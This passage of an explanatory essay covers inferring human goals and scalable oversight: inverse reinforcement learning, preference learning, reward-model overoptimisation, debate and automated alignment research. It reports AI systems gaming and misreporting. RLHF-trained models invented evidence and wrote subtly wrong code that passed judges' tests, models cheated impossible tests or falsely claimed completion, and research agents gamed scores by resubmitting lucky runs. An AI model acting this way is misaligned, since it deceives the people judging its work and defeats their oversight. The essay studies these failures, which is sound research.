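The third way is to combine what different people know. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, a model might work out the founder's birthplace even though neither expert could. This is the most promising of the three ways for tasks that nobody has done. For example, a model could combine a geologist's knowledge of tunnelling with a bus driver's knowledge of a hill and propose a route that neither would have thought of.

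Abreu and colleagues could check every answer against the facts of a world they had invented, but they acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions. Text about transit planning contains many people's knowledge of buses and tunnels, but no reliable answers about which network will serve a city best in 2060. Combining that knowledge might produce a better plan than any individual planner's, or just an unusual one.

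Copying text can also teach a model to sound more knowledgeable than it is. *Learning from imitation* explains that human demonstrators rely on background knowledge that the model lacks. For example, a planner who has ridden every route may write confidently that a hill needs more powerful buses. A model that copies this confident style without the planner's experience may make up a fact about the hill.

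Developers now usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. A current model doing something no person has done, such as proving a new theorem, is therefore only weak evidence about how far copying alone can go, because part of the improvement may come from reliably checking results, as it did for AlphaGo Zero.

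## Can the goal be inferred from what people do?

A system that copies a city's planners also copies their mistakes. If it could work out what the planners were trying to achieve, it might find a better way to do it. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to identify such goals by inferring a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

Inverse reinforcement learning suits tasks where people know roughly what they want but can't put numbers on it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car. The designer collects records of people driving and uses them to estimate how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, instead of having to decide the exact numbers.

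### Working backwards from behaviour

One early method goes through these steps:

1. The designer describes each situation by a list of features, such as the car's speed and its distance from the nearest pedestrian. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights are unknown.
2. The system starts with a random policy.
3. It looks for weights that make the expert's behaviour score higher than every policy it has produced so far, by as wide a margin as possible.
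4. It trains a new policy to maximise the reward with those weights, adds this policy to the collection and returns to step 3.

The designer still has to choose the features. If the features for a transit network don't include step-free access, no set of weights can show that the planners cared about it.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions can explain an expert's behaviour. Suppose there are finitely many states and the system knows what every action does. In each state, call the expert's choice action 1. The matrix P₁ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to every other state after action 1, and Pₐ holds them for some other action a. R lists the reward for each state, γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. The expert's behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every other action a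 and in every state,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who behaves like the expert from then on. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ compares the states the expert's action leads to with those the other action leads to. The condition therefore holds when the expert could never gain by switching to another action for one step.

A reward of zero for everything always satisfies it, because then no action is better than any other. Many more useful-looking rewards satisfy it too. Suppose a commuter can travel by tram or by bus each day and always takes the tram. The city is also thinking about a cable car, but hasn't built one. Whichever vehicle the commuter takes today, tomorrow's choice is the same, so everything after today cancels and the condition reduces to

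R(tram) ≥ R(bus).

The cable car has disappeared from the condition, so its reward can be any number.

| Reward for tram | Reward for bus | Reward for cable car | What to do about the cable car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Don't bother |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | Build it at once |
| 1 | 0 | −1,000 | Never build it |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | It makes no difference |

All four rows explain the commuter's behaviour perfectly. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) shows that this is typical. If one reward function makes the expert's choices strictly better than the alternatives, infinitely many do, even when functions that differ only in scale are counted as one.

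Ng and Russell suggested choosing among the candidate rewards by two rules of thumb. The reward should separate the expert's choice from the next best one by as much as possible, within a fixed limit, and most of its entries should be small or zero. With a limit of 1 and a mild preference for small rewards, these rules give the tram 1, the bus −1 and the cable car 0. The cable car's zero comes from the preference for small rewards, not from the commuter's behaviour.

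This matters little if the system only has to do the same job as the expert in the same conditions. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. It matters more when conditions change, because the common methods can leave too much about the reward function undetermined to guarantee good behaviour in a new environment, as Skalse (2025) shows in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A city that wants a better network than any it has seen needs the inferred goal to work in new conditions.

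Watching the expert in more situations can remove much of the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if an expert's choices include some randomness of a known kind, behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. Watching commuters in a city that has a cable car would give at least some information about cable cars, but a network unlike any that exists has no commuters to watch.

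### Tea or coffee

So far we have assumed that the expert chooses well, or nearly so. If the system also has to infer how well the expert chooses, the ambiguity becomes much worse. For example, if someone orders tea instead of coffee every morning, there are at least three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How the person decides | What a helper should bring |
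|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the better drink | Tea |
| Anti-rational tea-hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the worse drink | Coffee |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Orders tea regardless | Either |

The explanation that the person hates tea and orders what they hate most is absurd, but no observation can rule it out. Suppose the café adds cocoa and the person switches to it. The switch fits all three explanations, because the person may like cocoa even more than tea, hate it even more, or have a habit of ordering cocoa when it is on the menu. Any later order can be explained in the same three ways.

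Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the general result. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the decision rule that turns it into behaviour, biases included. The pair fits if p(R) is the person's actual behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some decision rule makes the pair fit, because p can be the rule "produce this behaviour whatever the reward". The proof takes one line and assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

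Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, about rewards between −1 and 1, to show how badly a system could do. Whatever policy the system follows, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour would make its regret (its shortfall from the best policy) at least half the worst possible regret.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The anti-rational tea-hater looks like a needlessly complicated explanation, so a preference for short explanations might seem to rule it out.

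Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose someone has found the simplest pair (p, R) that fits. Applying p to R gives the person's behaviour. From there, a few more short instructions produce each of the three silly explanations:

- For the creature of habit, the rule is "do this" and every reward is zero.
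- For the perfectly rational person, the rule is "take the action with the highest immediate reward", and each action the person takes has a reward of 1 and every other action a reward of 0.
- For the perfectly anti-rational person, both the rule and the rewards from the previous explanation change sign.

All three are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. The third trick works on any pair, including the true one. If p makes sensible use of R, then the rule that does the opposite, applied to −R, gives the same behaviour. The program needs only two extra minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what people want from its exact opposite.

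The true explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, since it has to include people's actual biases. For instance, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and an accurate decision rule would have to reflect that this effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann state this claim about length as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

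People still judge each other's preferences all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have got these from observation alone. A designer can build in such assumptions too. The assumption that people usually order the drink they prefer would rule out the idea that a tea drinker hates tea. It is much harder to think of an equally safe assumption about people who plan transit networks.

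### Unlimited data and still no model of mistakes

Paul Christiano had raised the same difficulty less formally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay from his blog that was copied to Arbital. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because it removes all the practical obstacles, and he thought it was still wide open.

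Inferring a goal from what a person does is hard because people make mistakes. A perfectly accurate model of a planner only reproduces the planner, mistakes included, whereas in most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one. To do better than the planner, the system has to separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should discard. Christiano therefore considers the model of human error the main part of the method, although researchers tend to treat it as a detail.

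Suppose planners keep choosing a tunnel over a tram line on the street. They forecast that the tunnel will cost 300 million and the street line 200 million, but tunnels always end up costing 450 million. If the planners believe their forecasts, their choice shows only that they value quiet streets at 100 million or more. That value may well be below the 250 million extra that a tunnel really costs, and if it is, a better system would build on the street. If the planners expect the overrun and quote a low figure to get the project approved, they must value quiet streets at 250 million or more, and the tunnel is right. Their behaviour is the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires an assumption about when planners are honest.

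Christiano thought that simple models of human error had been good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one point to another, where people behave almost rationally and their deviations can be described as small random errors. He expected these models to fail for designing a city or running a company. He also doubted that cognitive science would help, since the most principled answer to what the human brain is optimising may be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by their goals.

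He expected ordinary progress in AI to make human behaviour fairly predictable, and language models have achieved much of this. They were also trained on plenty of complaints about expensive tunnels, so a model could probably name many of the planners' mistakes. This is a practical way to borrow people's normative assumptions. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, views about what is rational vary between cultures, and researchers have changed participants' minds by arguing with them, so someone would still have to decide whose view of the tunnel to use.

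### Ordinary ways to misread people

The tea-hater is a philosopher's example, but in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe errors that could easily happen in practice.

Some mistaken inferences come from wrong assumptions about what the person knew. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. It may also infer that a person who keeps forgetting their password enjoys resetting it. Other mistakes come from wrong assumptions about what the person could do. A wheelchair user who never takes the tram because the station has steps would seem to dislike trams, and a city that relied on this inference might never install a lift.

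Steinhardt and Evans also ran a small simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. One model assumed that she acted rationally apart from random noise. After she had relaxed for six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing mattering less to her than the effort. When she finished after all, the model treated her whole record as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had begun. A second model allowed that she might give too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

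The first model's mistake was systematic, so more days of waiting made it worse. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would have widened the gap between the two models.

Long projects also make goals harder to infer. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person likes boring work will predict 99% of their days correctly. A model that identifies the right goal but makes small errors about how the work leads to it could easily predict fewer days correctly. Training that rewards accurate predictions would then favour the model with the wrong goal. Similarly, a system given only the first nine years of records from a ten-year tunnel project might infer that the city's goal was to dig up roads.

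Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect a good model to pick up the detailed differences in behavior between people who study for an exam and people who read for pleasure. But they point out that models with the right underlying structure don't always predict better. Linguists expected language models based on grammatical trees to beat models that used only the preceding words, but they didn't.

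### How much harm does a small error do?

A designer can improve a model of people by adding known biases, but the model will never be perfect. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct model does not always give a nearly correct reward.

They examine three common models of behaviour. In one, the person always acts optimally. In another, called Boltzmann-rational, the probability of an action a in a state s is proportional to

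exp(βQ(s, a)),

where Q is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how consistently the person picks good actions. The third also combines reward-seeking with randomness. Skalse and Abate measure the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the inferred and true rewards rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders.

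| What the model gets slightly wrong | Possible error in the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| How noisy the person's choices are (in the two noisy models) | 0 |
| How much the person discounts the future | At least about 0.5 |
| What the person's actions lead to | At least about 0.5 |
| The record of the person's behaviour (in the two noisy models) | Up to 1 |

The last three results hold however small the mistake is. The one about discounting follows from potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. If a person's discount factor is γ, their behaviour therefore can't reveal whether their true reward includes added terms of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose the algorithm assumes a factor of 0.95 and the person's is really 0.96. The added terms cancel at 0.95, but at 0.96 each later visit to a state leaves a remainder of

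(0.95 − 0.96)Φ(s) = −0.01Φ(s),

before discounting. If Φ is 1,000 for some state, the inferred reward has acquired a penalty of 10 for going there, which the person never had. Published estimates of how people discount the future differ by far more than 0.01.

The result about imperfect records depends on people who choose almost at random. Under the Boltzmann formula, a person chooses tea 50.5% of the time if β times the advantage of tea is 0.02, and 49.5% of the time if they prefer coffee by the same amount. It would take tens of thousands of cups to tell these two people apart reliably, and a slight error in the count would reverse the inferred preference.

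This hardly matters for hot drinks, because someone who chooses almost at random probably doesn't care much. But people also choose almost at random when they care a great deal and can't tell which option is better. This may well describe a planner choosing between two networks for 2060. People's choices therefore reveal less about what they want from a task as it gets harder.

These theorems prove that, in the worst case, a badly wrong reward can fit the data, but a sensible algorithm might still avoid it, for example by refusing to consider a Φ as large as 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate rewards could help, provided the true one is still among them. Skalse's thesis shows that fixing the overall size of the rewards isn't enough to prevent the error from imperfect records. It also mentions experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that wrong models of people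 can cause large errors, but the errors shrink as the models improve. These findings are more encouraging than the theorems and suggest that better models are worth building even without a guarantee.

### Letting the system stay uncertain and ask

The usual reply is that the system shouldn't settle on one reward function. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot play a game with a shared reward that only the person knows. The robot aims to maximize the person's reward, so if it often sees someone fetch coffee in the morning, it learns to bring them coffee rather than to get coffee for itself.

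The person knows that the robot is learning, which changes what they should do. An expert working alone takes the most efficient route, but a teacher may do better with a less efficient one that shows the robot more. For example, a planner might deliberately draw an extreme network, with a lift at every station, to show how much access matters. The robot can also ask questions or wait if acting on a wrong guess would be harmful.

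Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies similar reasoning to a reward function written by a designer. The system treats the function as evidence of what the designer wanted, assuming that it produces good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, a designer writes a reward for crossing grass and dirt but forgets about lava. When the robot meets lava, it considers many possible reward values for lava and takes a cautious route around it.

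This is an improvement in the example of the commuter's cable car. The system would keep the whole range from −1,000 to 1,000 and consult someone before building anything, instead of choosing an arbitrary number. It also makes better use of incomplete instructions.

But both methods learn from people through a model of how people behave, and the model can be wrong. In CoastRunners, the score produced bad behaviour even in the game it was meant for, where the boat went in circles. A system that assumed OpenAI had chosen the score because it led to good races in that game would take the circling as evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

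Asking more people doesn't necessarily correct the model either. Suppose a system is deciding whether to close several village bus lines and starts out undecided about whether residents care more about speed or access. Closing the lines gains 10 points if residents care more about speed and loses 100 if they care more about access, so the system should close them only if it is at least 91% sure that residents care more about speed. It asks ten planners, each of whom is right 80% of the time, and all ten answer "speed".

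If their errors are independent, each answer multiplies the odds by 4, and ten answers bring them to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. But if the planners all learned from the same textbook and make the same mistakes, ten answers are worth no more than one. The odds are then 4 to 1, or 80%, and closing the lines has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

A system that assumes independence will close the lines and, on that assumption, have no further reason to ask. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Milli and colleagues on the same danger, where a system with a wrong model of the person's reward confidently makes disastrous decisions.

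Asking people also works only for questions they can answer. Residents can say whether they would walk five minutes further for a more frequent bus. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person knows the reward, but nobody can say with much confidence which complete network they would be glad to have in thirty years.

### Adding assumptions and other evidence

Some researchers have built particular biases into the model, as Steinhardt and Evans did for Alice. Others have modelled people's attitudes to risk. These models are more accurate, but each corrects only for the biases its designers thought to include.

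Other evidence can help too. Jiang and Singh, with Kareem Amin, studied a system that acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever the system surprises the person, they show it what they would have done instead. This tests the inferred reward in many situations and focuses the person's effort where the reward is wrong. But the method requires someone who would have acted well, and an excellent transit plan could surprise a planner as much as a terrible one. Researchers have also combined demonstrations with people's comparisons of different attempts.

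A more ambitious idea is to learn the model of mistakes from tasks where the goal is already known. A city could ask its planners to design networks in a simulation with a published scoring rule. Any gap between their scores and the best possible score would be a mistake by definition. The system could learn how such mistakes arise, then use that to infer the planners' goals from their real designs.

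Skalse's thesis mentions a 2019 experiment by Shah and colleagues that learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, and reports that they ran into significant practical difficulties. For a transit system, the method also assumes that planners make the same mistakes in a simulation as in a real city. In a simulation, they could learn their score within an hour and would soon stop underestimating the cost of tunnels. In a real city, they might keep making that mistake because they could retire before the tunnel opened.

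## What can replace demonstrations, and where does it stop working?

Planners can't show a system the best transit network, and their past choices don't determine what they would want from a better one. But people can judge attempts at many tasks they can't perform themselves. For tasks too large for people to judge unaided, researchers have proposed several ways to help them.

### Learning from comparisons

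In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot with one leg and no arms to do a backflip. They used a reward model that learned from people's choices between pairs of short clips of the robot moving.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If the numbers add up to r₁ for one clip and r₂ for the other, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first clip is

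P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. People sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference is clear, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the 95% to about 91%.

Training then adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty over all the human comparisons. If we ignore the random answers, the penalty for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. If the model gave the two clips 73% and 27%, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chose the first and 1.31 when the person chose the second.

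Three processes run at the same time:

1. The robot practises, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to raise the reward model's score.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from this practice and shows them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far.

The researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs the models disagreed on most. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

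The robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours, and that a reward function the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. On eight standard robot tasks with a known score, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the score.

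People have to keep judging while the system learns. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal, because the early clips didn't show what a better player would do. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on and on. A city that asked planners to rate only a system's first, clumsy designs would have a similar problem once the designs improved.

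### Attempts that only look good

The method also depends on what the judges can see. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball had placed itself between the ball and the camera. OpenAI solved this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can optimise a reward model before its answers get worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against these, and measured how the gold score changed.

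The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one that the small reward model rates highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the output from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for this method equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The score rises until d = α/2β and then falls. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it changes like this:

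| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, the answer that the small reward model scores highest out of 22,000 is no better than the one it scores highest out of six, though its score is higher. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, R = d(α − β log d).

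Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that the reward model scores two points above the mean would then have an expected gold score one point above the mean. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. Since the gold score fell, the reward model must have been wrong in some other way, or its noise must not have fit these assumptions.

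More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. The gold score began to decline at almost the same d for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. This is some evidence against the idea that larger systems always exploit a flawed reward sooner, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

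Later methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. A city therefore couldn't use their results to calculate how many comparisons it would need.

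These curves describe the gap between a learned judge and the gold model it copies. They can't show what happens when the judge being copied is wrong, because the gold model is right by definition.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied human judges who can be wrong. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model on a reward model of human judgements. The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

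They then asked people to judge work the models had produced before and after this training. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
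|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model for general chat | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, the judges' accuracy fell from slightly above chance to below it. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers in the reading task. In the programming task, they wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the judges' own tests despite being partly wrong.

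Nobody told the models to mislead anyone, so this is stronger evidence than experiments that plant the behaviour. A detection method did no better than chance here, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model with planted flaws.

The programming result needs more caution. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, a choice based on how students check code. This reward agreed with human judges almost as well as the judges agreed with each other, but it could train models to write programs that pass only easy tests. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. Judges given a whole afternoon would have caught more mistakes, but planners assessing a network for 2060 would have no answer to check it against even after a year.

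The same pattern appeared in the rubric experiments of 2026, where language models were the judges and their scores kept rising while the answers got worse. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. People can catch this fairly easily now, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to become harder to catch as tasks get more difficult.

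### Splitting the question

For tasks that people can neither show nor judge, iterated amplification has a person H split a question into parts for copies of a system X. Together they may do slightly better than X would by itself, so X can learn from their joint answers. The 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues turns this into four processes that run at the same time:

1. H receives a question, asks X several subquestions one after another, and uses the replies to give an answer.
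2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate H's part: which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions in the same way.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without splitting the question.

At first X answers at random and can't help H, so H can answer only the easiest questions. Once X has learned to answer those, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones.

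For example, in one of the five test puzzles, a table sends each of 64 numbers to another number, and the task is to find where a number ends up after k steps. H can look up single steps. For 13 steps, H asks X where the number is after six steps, asks for six more steps from there, and then looks up the last one. Without X, H can manage two or three steps. Once X has learned these, the two together can manage up to seven, and as X learns each longer range, the limit rises to 15, 31 and finally 63.

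X learned all five puzzles, at worst somewhat more slowly than a system trained on the correct answers, which needed tens of millions of them. Iterated amplification needed no correct answers and consulted H only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, though it used about twice as much computing power for each question.

Errors can build up when answers depend on other answers. If X gets 99% of the easiest questions right, and each harder level needs two correct answers from the level below, accuracy at the fifth level is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, even with no new mistakes at the harder levels. In the puzzles, accuracy fell only slightly from each level to the next, probably because X could practise each level many times.

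The paper acknowledges how much its experiments simplify the problem. H was a short program instead of a person, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The training questions also have to include every subquestion that H might ask, which is easy to arrange when the subquestions are steps through a table but hard when they are about a city.

The paper's appendix splits up the transit question by hand. One line of questions about cost goes like this:

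- Which design costs less in total?
- Which design will cost less to build?
- What did comparable projects cost?
- How does this project differ from them?

Anyone with access to the accounts can check what an earlier tunnel cost, but how the new tunnel differs is partly a matter of judgement. Other questions are about how to weigh costs today against costs decades away. H can look up interest rates for these, but no accounts record how patient the city's residents are.

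Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such value judgements from how H combines the answers. The method has no other definition of a good transit network, so if H always gives too little weight to village bus lines, X will learn to do the same, however well it estimates the cost of a tunnel.

### Debate and recursive reward modelling

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. It also breaks questions into smaller ones, but two opposing systems choose what to examine. Each system defends a different answer, and a person decides which wins. If one system claims that a tram line will pay for itself, the other can challenge the passenger forecast, then the population estimate behind it, and finally one figure in that estimate, so the person only has to check that figure.

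Debate could save a judge a lot of work. If every claim rests on ten others, there are 1,000 claims to check three levels down. In a debate, the opponents choose one claim at each level, and the judge examines only the last.

The method assumes that a wrong answer always has a flaw that the opponent can find and the judge can recognise when shown it. This is plausible for a proof, which a single false step can invalidate, but less so for a forecast that rests on fifty weak reasons. A persuasive debater might also win by confusing the judge, as the trained models in the reading task did, though they had no opponent to correct them.

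Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in their 2018 paper, applies learning from comparisons repeatedly. People first train simple assistants whose work they can judge, such as one that checks passenger forecasts and one that looks for errors in budgets. They then use these assistants to judge a system that designs whole networks. That system could in turn help them judge something harder.

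The proposal assumes that, at every level, help with evaluating a task is easier to judge than the task itself. This seems to hold at the first level, since a budget check is easier to judge than a network design. But if the forecasting assistant learned to produce figures that only look careful, the people judging the network would trust those figures over their own doubts.

### Can a strong system learn from a weak teacher?

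These methods are meant to improve the judge. A capable system might also do the right thing despite learning from a poor judge, because its abilities already exceed the judge's and training only has to indicate what people want. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training a strong language model on labels from a weak one, which stood in for the human judge.

They first trained the weak model on a task, then trained the strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the strong model on the correct answers to see how well it could do. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

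PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The copy's score counts as the best possible score here. If the teacher gets 60% right, the copy 80% and the student 75%, the student has closed 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the copy, so the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. A student that only reproduces its teacher's answers has a PGR of 0.

A GPT-4 model trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks when an extra term in training encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers. Results were much worse for reward modelling, where the student learns to predict which chat answer people prefer, and simple training recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between teacher and student. RLHF relies on this kind of judgement, and the researchers warned that RLHF might scale poorly to systems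 more capable than people.

The design also helps the weak teacher, because GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these language tasks well. The teacher could therefore draw out knowledge the model already had. For a transit network in 2060, the model may have no such knowledge.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* announced a large improvement, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a student on a weak teacher's labels. The task was again to predict people's preferences between chat answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

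The 0.97 probably overstates what a city could expect. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, so the test data guided their search. They also gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not foreseen, such as picking lucky runs. Their best method carried over to mathematics and programming, but another worked on only one of the two. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score improved by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's knowledge well enough.

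The agents could improve so quickly because the researchers knew the correct answers and returned a score within moments. The study is therefore good evidence that AI systems can search for training methods when a score exists. It does not establish whether a method found this way still works when nobody knows the answers, which is what matters for transit planning.

### Automated researchers and measurable failures

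Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave similar agents a wider task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in other language models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, making unsupported claims and reward hacking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one chip and saw the score. Each search lasted up to 48 hours.

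Chen and colleagues picked the ten faults partly because each had a measurable score, and contrast them with problems that are hard to supervise. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of their improvements on those benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore get 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This scoring made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test. When the researchers used only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

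For every fault, the agents' top method also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In tests with Petri, a tool in which one language model puts another through difficult conversations, these methods reduced nearly all the faults. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

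The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to describe one idea and could not test and revise it. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct.

A smaller experiment comes closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a Petri test of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the test covers only these ten faults, and the researchers didn't check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

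The agents sometimes cheated even with these precautions. A monitoring program and a second review identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 methods was included in the reported results. Chen and colleagues warn that a system that pursued reward more strongly could overfit the hidden tests or tamper with the scoring.

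*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study, said that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", determines whether a fix works. The later version drops "Reliably" from the title, adds "Well-characterized", and refers instead to benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance. This is more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks and language models graded some of the answers. If a city could write ten good benchmarks for a transit network, it would already have solved much of its problem.

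### Can people reduce hard questions to ones they can check?

Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all assume that a person who can't judge a whole answer alone can judge its parts, or can judge the whole with help from systems whose work they can check.

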